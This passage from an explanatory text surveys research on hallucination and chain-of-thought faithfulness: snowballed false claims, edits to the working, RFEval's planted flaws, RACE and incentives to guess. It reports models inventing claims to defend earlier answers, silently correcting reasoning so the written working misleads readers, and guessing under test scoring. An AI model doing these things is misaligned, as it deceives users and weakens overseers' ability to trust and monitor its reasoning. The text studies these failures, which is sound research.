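GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.4% of the time. In those replies, the model had to choose its answer in a single forward pass, before writing any working. In theory, one pass is not enough for large problems of this kind, but it is unclear from the theory whether a four-digit number counts as large.

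Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime, which it is. GPT-4 said it was not and gave 13 × 745 = 9,677 as the reason, but the product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9,677. Zhang and colleagues use the term *snowballing* for cases where a model makes a false claim to support an earlier mistake, but rejects the same claim when asked about it separately.

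The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer, and how often it then rejected its own supporting claim.

| Topic | ChatGPT: wrong answers | Claim rejected later | GPT-4: wrong answers | Claim rejected later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

Averaged over the three topics, Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%. (For ChatGPT on senators, the paper prints 68.6%, but its own count of 98 out of 153 gives 64.1%, which would lower the average to 66%.)

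The error rates partly reflect a model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no", because all the questions on a topic had the same right answer. A model that always answered "no" would get every question about primes wrong and every question about senators right. The follow-up questions always concerned a false claim, so a tendency to answer "no" would also look like recognition of the mistake. But GPT-4 had no general tendency to answer "no", since it wrongly answered "yes" to 88.4% of the original questions about flights.

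The supporting claims are different kinds of hallucination. An invented flight is a context inconsistency because it contradicts the list in the prompt. The product 13 × 745 = 9,677 is a miscalculation, and GPT-4's claim that Senator John P. Hale had studied at the University of Pennsylvania is a factual error. Each one supported an answer that the model had already given. This pattern is more specific than self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make any later mistake more likely.

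Asking the models to "think step by step" removed most of the wrong answers. GPT-4's error rate fell to 7.4% on primes, 4.2% on flights and zero on senators, and ChatGPT's fell to 0.4%, 27.8% and zero. Snowballing still occurred in the written steps. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when only two did, and then named a third that did not exist. Of the 58 wrong answers that GPT-4 still gave, 55 included a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature made little difference to the errors or the snowballing.

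The two models date from 2022 and 2023. Reasoning models write their working before the answer, so the first word of a reply no longer fixes the answer. But a network may still favour an answer before the working begins, and readers cannot tell this from the order of the text.

### Editing the working

Researchers can test whether the working matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four kinds of change:

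- They cut the working off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the working.
- They replaced the working with rows of dots.

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% to 20% in the model's working, and the model correctly calculated 20% of 30% as 6%. But 6% was not among the options, and the model concluded that the answer was "therefore" 4.67%. That step is invalid, and the original answer of 7.2% was an option slightly closer to 6%. The change of answer shows that the model was using its working.

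The model relied on its written steps much more for some question sets than for others. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and accuracy was 43% with them and 28% without. On three sets of school science questions, the steps changed fewer than 10% of answers. The model got 96% of the easiest set right with or without the steps, so they were mostly unnecessary there. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the model relied on its steps more than it did on any other set except AQuA, but its accuracy rose by only one point.

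Rewording the written steps hardly affected accuracy, so their benefit did not come from information hidden in the choice of words. Replacing the written steps with dots did not help, which suggests that the model was not using the extra forward passes alone to do useful calculations.

Larger models seemed to depend less on written steps. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after writing out its working than the model with 175 billion did. In a separate test on addition, answers with and without working matched more often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text.

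If the answer stays the same after an edit to the written steps, the model may have ignored them, or it may have noticed the planted mistake and corrected it without comment. The original steps may also accurately describe a calculation that the network had already completed. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that steps written after the fact can still be faithful, and they had no independent record of the model's internal computation to compare them with.

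### Planted flaws in reasoning models

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, logic and law. Each model first solved the problem normally. The researchers then took a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer, which OpenAI's o3 had written in advance, and placed it at the start of the model's own reasoning. The model continued from there.

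Han and colleagues use the word *stance* for the answer that a passage supports. They count a model's reasoning on a problem as faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Stance consistency: the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all support the same answer, or the model says what was wrong with the earlier passage when it changes course. This must hold both with and without the planted flaw.
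- Causal influence: after the flaw, the model's new reasoning or its final answer supports a different answer from before.

In symbols, RF = χ(o) · χ(o′) · κ(o, o′), where o is the normal output and o′ is the output after the planted flaw. χ is 1 if an output is consistent, and κ is 1 if the flaw had an influence. The reasoning counts as faithful only if every factor is 1.

For example, a model solving 2x = 8 might normally give consistent reasoning for x = 4, while the planted passage contains an argument that x = 3.

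| What the model does next | Consistent? | Influenced? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers 3 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Continues to reason towards 3 but answers 4 without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Switches to 4 without comment and answers 4 | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out that 8 ÷ 2 is 4, not 3, and answers 4 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The result in the last row follows from the formula but seems too harsh. The model's output identifies the mistake in the flawed step and explains the correction, but the row fails because the model returned to its original answer. The first row passes even though its answer is wrong.

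By this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Most of the failures came from inconsistent stances after the planted flaw. Inconsistency in the models' normal outputs was comparatively rare, so the figure does not mean that half of ordinary answers are disconnected from their reasoning. It also does not measure how many answers were correct. Han and colleagues found no significant relationship between faithfulness and accuracy after allowing for differences between models and tasks.

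Faithfulness scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. They were lowest in code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest in legal decisions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model must correct a wrong step to complete a mathematical solution, and often does so without writing the correction down, whereas a legal argument can reasonably support more than one conclusion. The formula may also contribute to the gap, because models that can recalculate an answer have more chances to return to the right one.

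Further training by reinforcement learning lowered the share of faithful outputs. For MiMo-7B, it fell from 60.1% after training on example solutions to 46.3% after reinforcement learning. For Olmo-3-7B, it fell from 61.4% to 50.9%. Han and colleagues point out that current rewards mostly depend on the format and the final answer, so a model's reward does not drop if its reasoning does not lead to that answer.

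Qwen3 reasoning models kept their running sums accurate by ignoring planted totals, but RFEval would give a model a lower score for similar behaviour within its own reasoning. An unstated correction helps a reader who only wants the right total, but it misleads anyone reading the working to learn how the model reached that total.

The main results cover only open-weight models, because closed ones often have safeguards that make their reasoning hard to edit. The researchers also relied on o3 to identify the stances, though its judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators.

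### Comparing several attempts

People who cannot edit a model's reasoning can still ask it the same question several times. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, a system that compares both the answers and the reasoning.

In the paper's example, a user asks in which city a multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four replies name New York, which makes the answer look reliable, but the reasoning in the replies differs on which company it is. One reply identifies it as Smith Barney, and another connects it with the advertising firm Ogilvy.

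RACE takes one main reply and five random samples. A small language model first reduces each piece of reasoning to the steps that support its answer. The system then adds up four scores, with a higher total meaning a greater risk of hallucination:

- how strongly the steps in the main reply conflict with the reasoning in the samples
- how much the sampled answers differ in meaning
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers
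- what share of the names and other entities in the full reasoning is missing from the shortened version, which may be a sign of speculation

Wang and colleagues tested RACE on four sets of factual questions with seven reasoning models. Given a hallucinated answer and a sound one, RACE gave the hallucinated answer the higher score between 72% and 91% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Guessing would achieve 50%. RACE usually did better than methods that use only the answers. For QwQ-32B, it reached 81.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 78.2% for the best of these methods, but on SQuAD it reached 77.4% and one of them reached 80.3%.

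The system tests for factual errors in the final answer. It does not check whether each step follows from the last, and agreement between attempts cannot show that it does. If a model turns 2x = 8 into x = 3 every time, its reasoning and answers will match across attempts, and comparing them will not reveal the error, just as voting failed in Checkers Jumping.

### Rewards for guessing

Claude 3.5 Haiku could have replied that it was unable to calculate the cosine. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and testing reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance. The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that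 nine, including the mathematics tests MATH and Omni-MATH, mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so a guess with an even chance of being right loses 4 points on average.

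This incentive applies to both facts and calculations, but the reasons for uncertainty differ. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining will be at least about the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although it was told to answer only if it knew the date.

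Later training can teach a model to decline such questions. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, and that features for familiar names override this default. The override can lead the model to invent an answer when it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. No such default stopped the model from making up a value for the cosine.

The proof about birthdays does not apply to calculations, because a calculation follows a rule. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors on such tasks to models poorly suited to them. Their example is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably finds the single D by spelling out the word. A calculator would also have given Claude 3.5 Haiku the cosine, but neither longer reasoning nor a calculator can supply an unknown birthday.

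The incentive to guess therefore helps explain why a model invents the result of a calculation it cannot do. It explains less about the step from 2x = 8 to x = 3, because a model that can divide 8 by 2 has no reason to answer "I don't know". Penalties for wrong answers would encourage a model to hold back only if it could tell that a step was doubtful. Sun and colleagues' probes suggest that Gemma 2 2B contains at least some information about whether a step is doubtful when it does addition.
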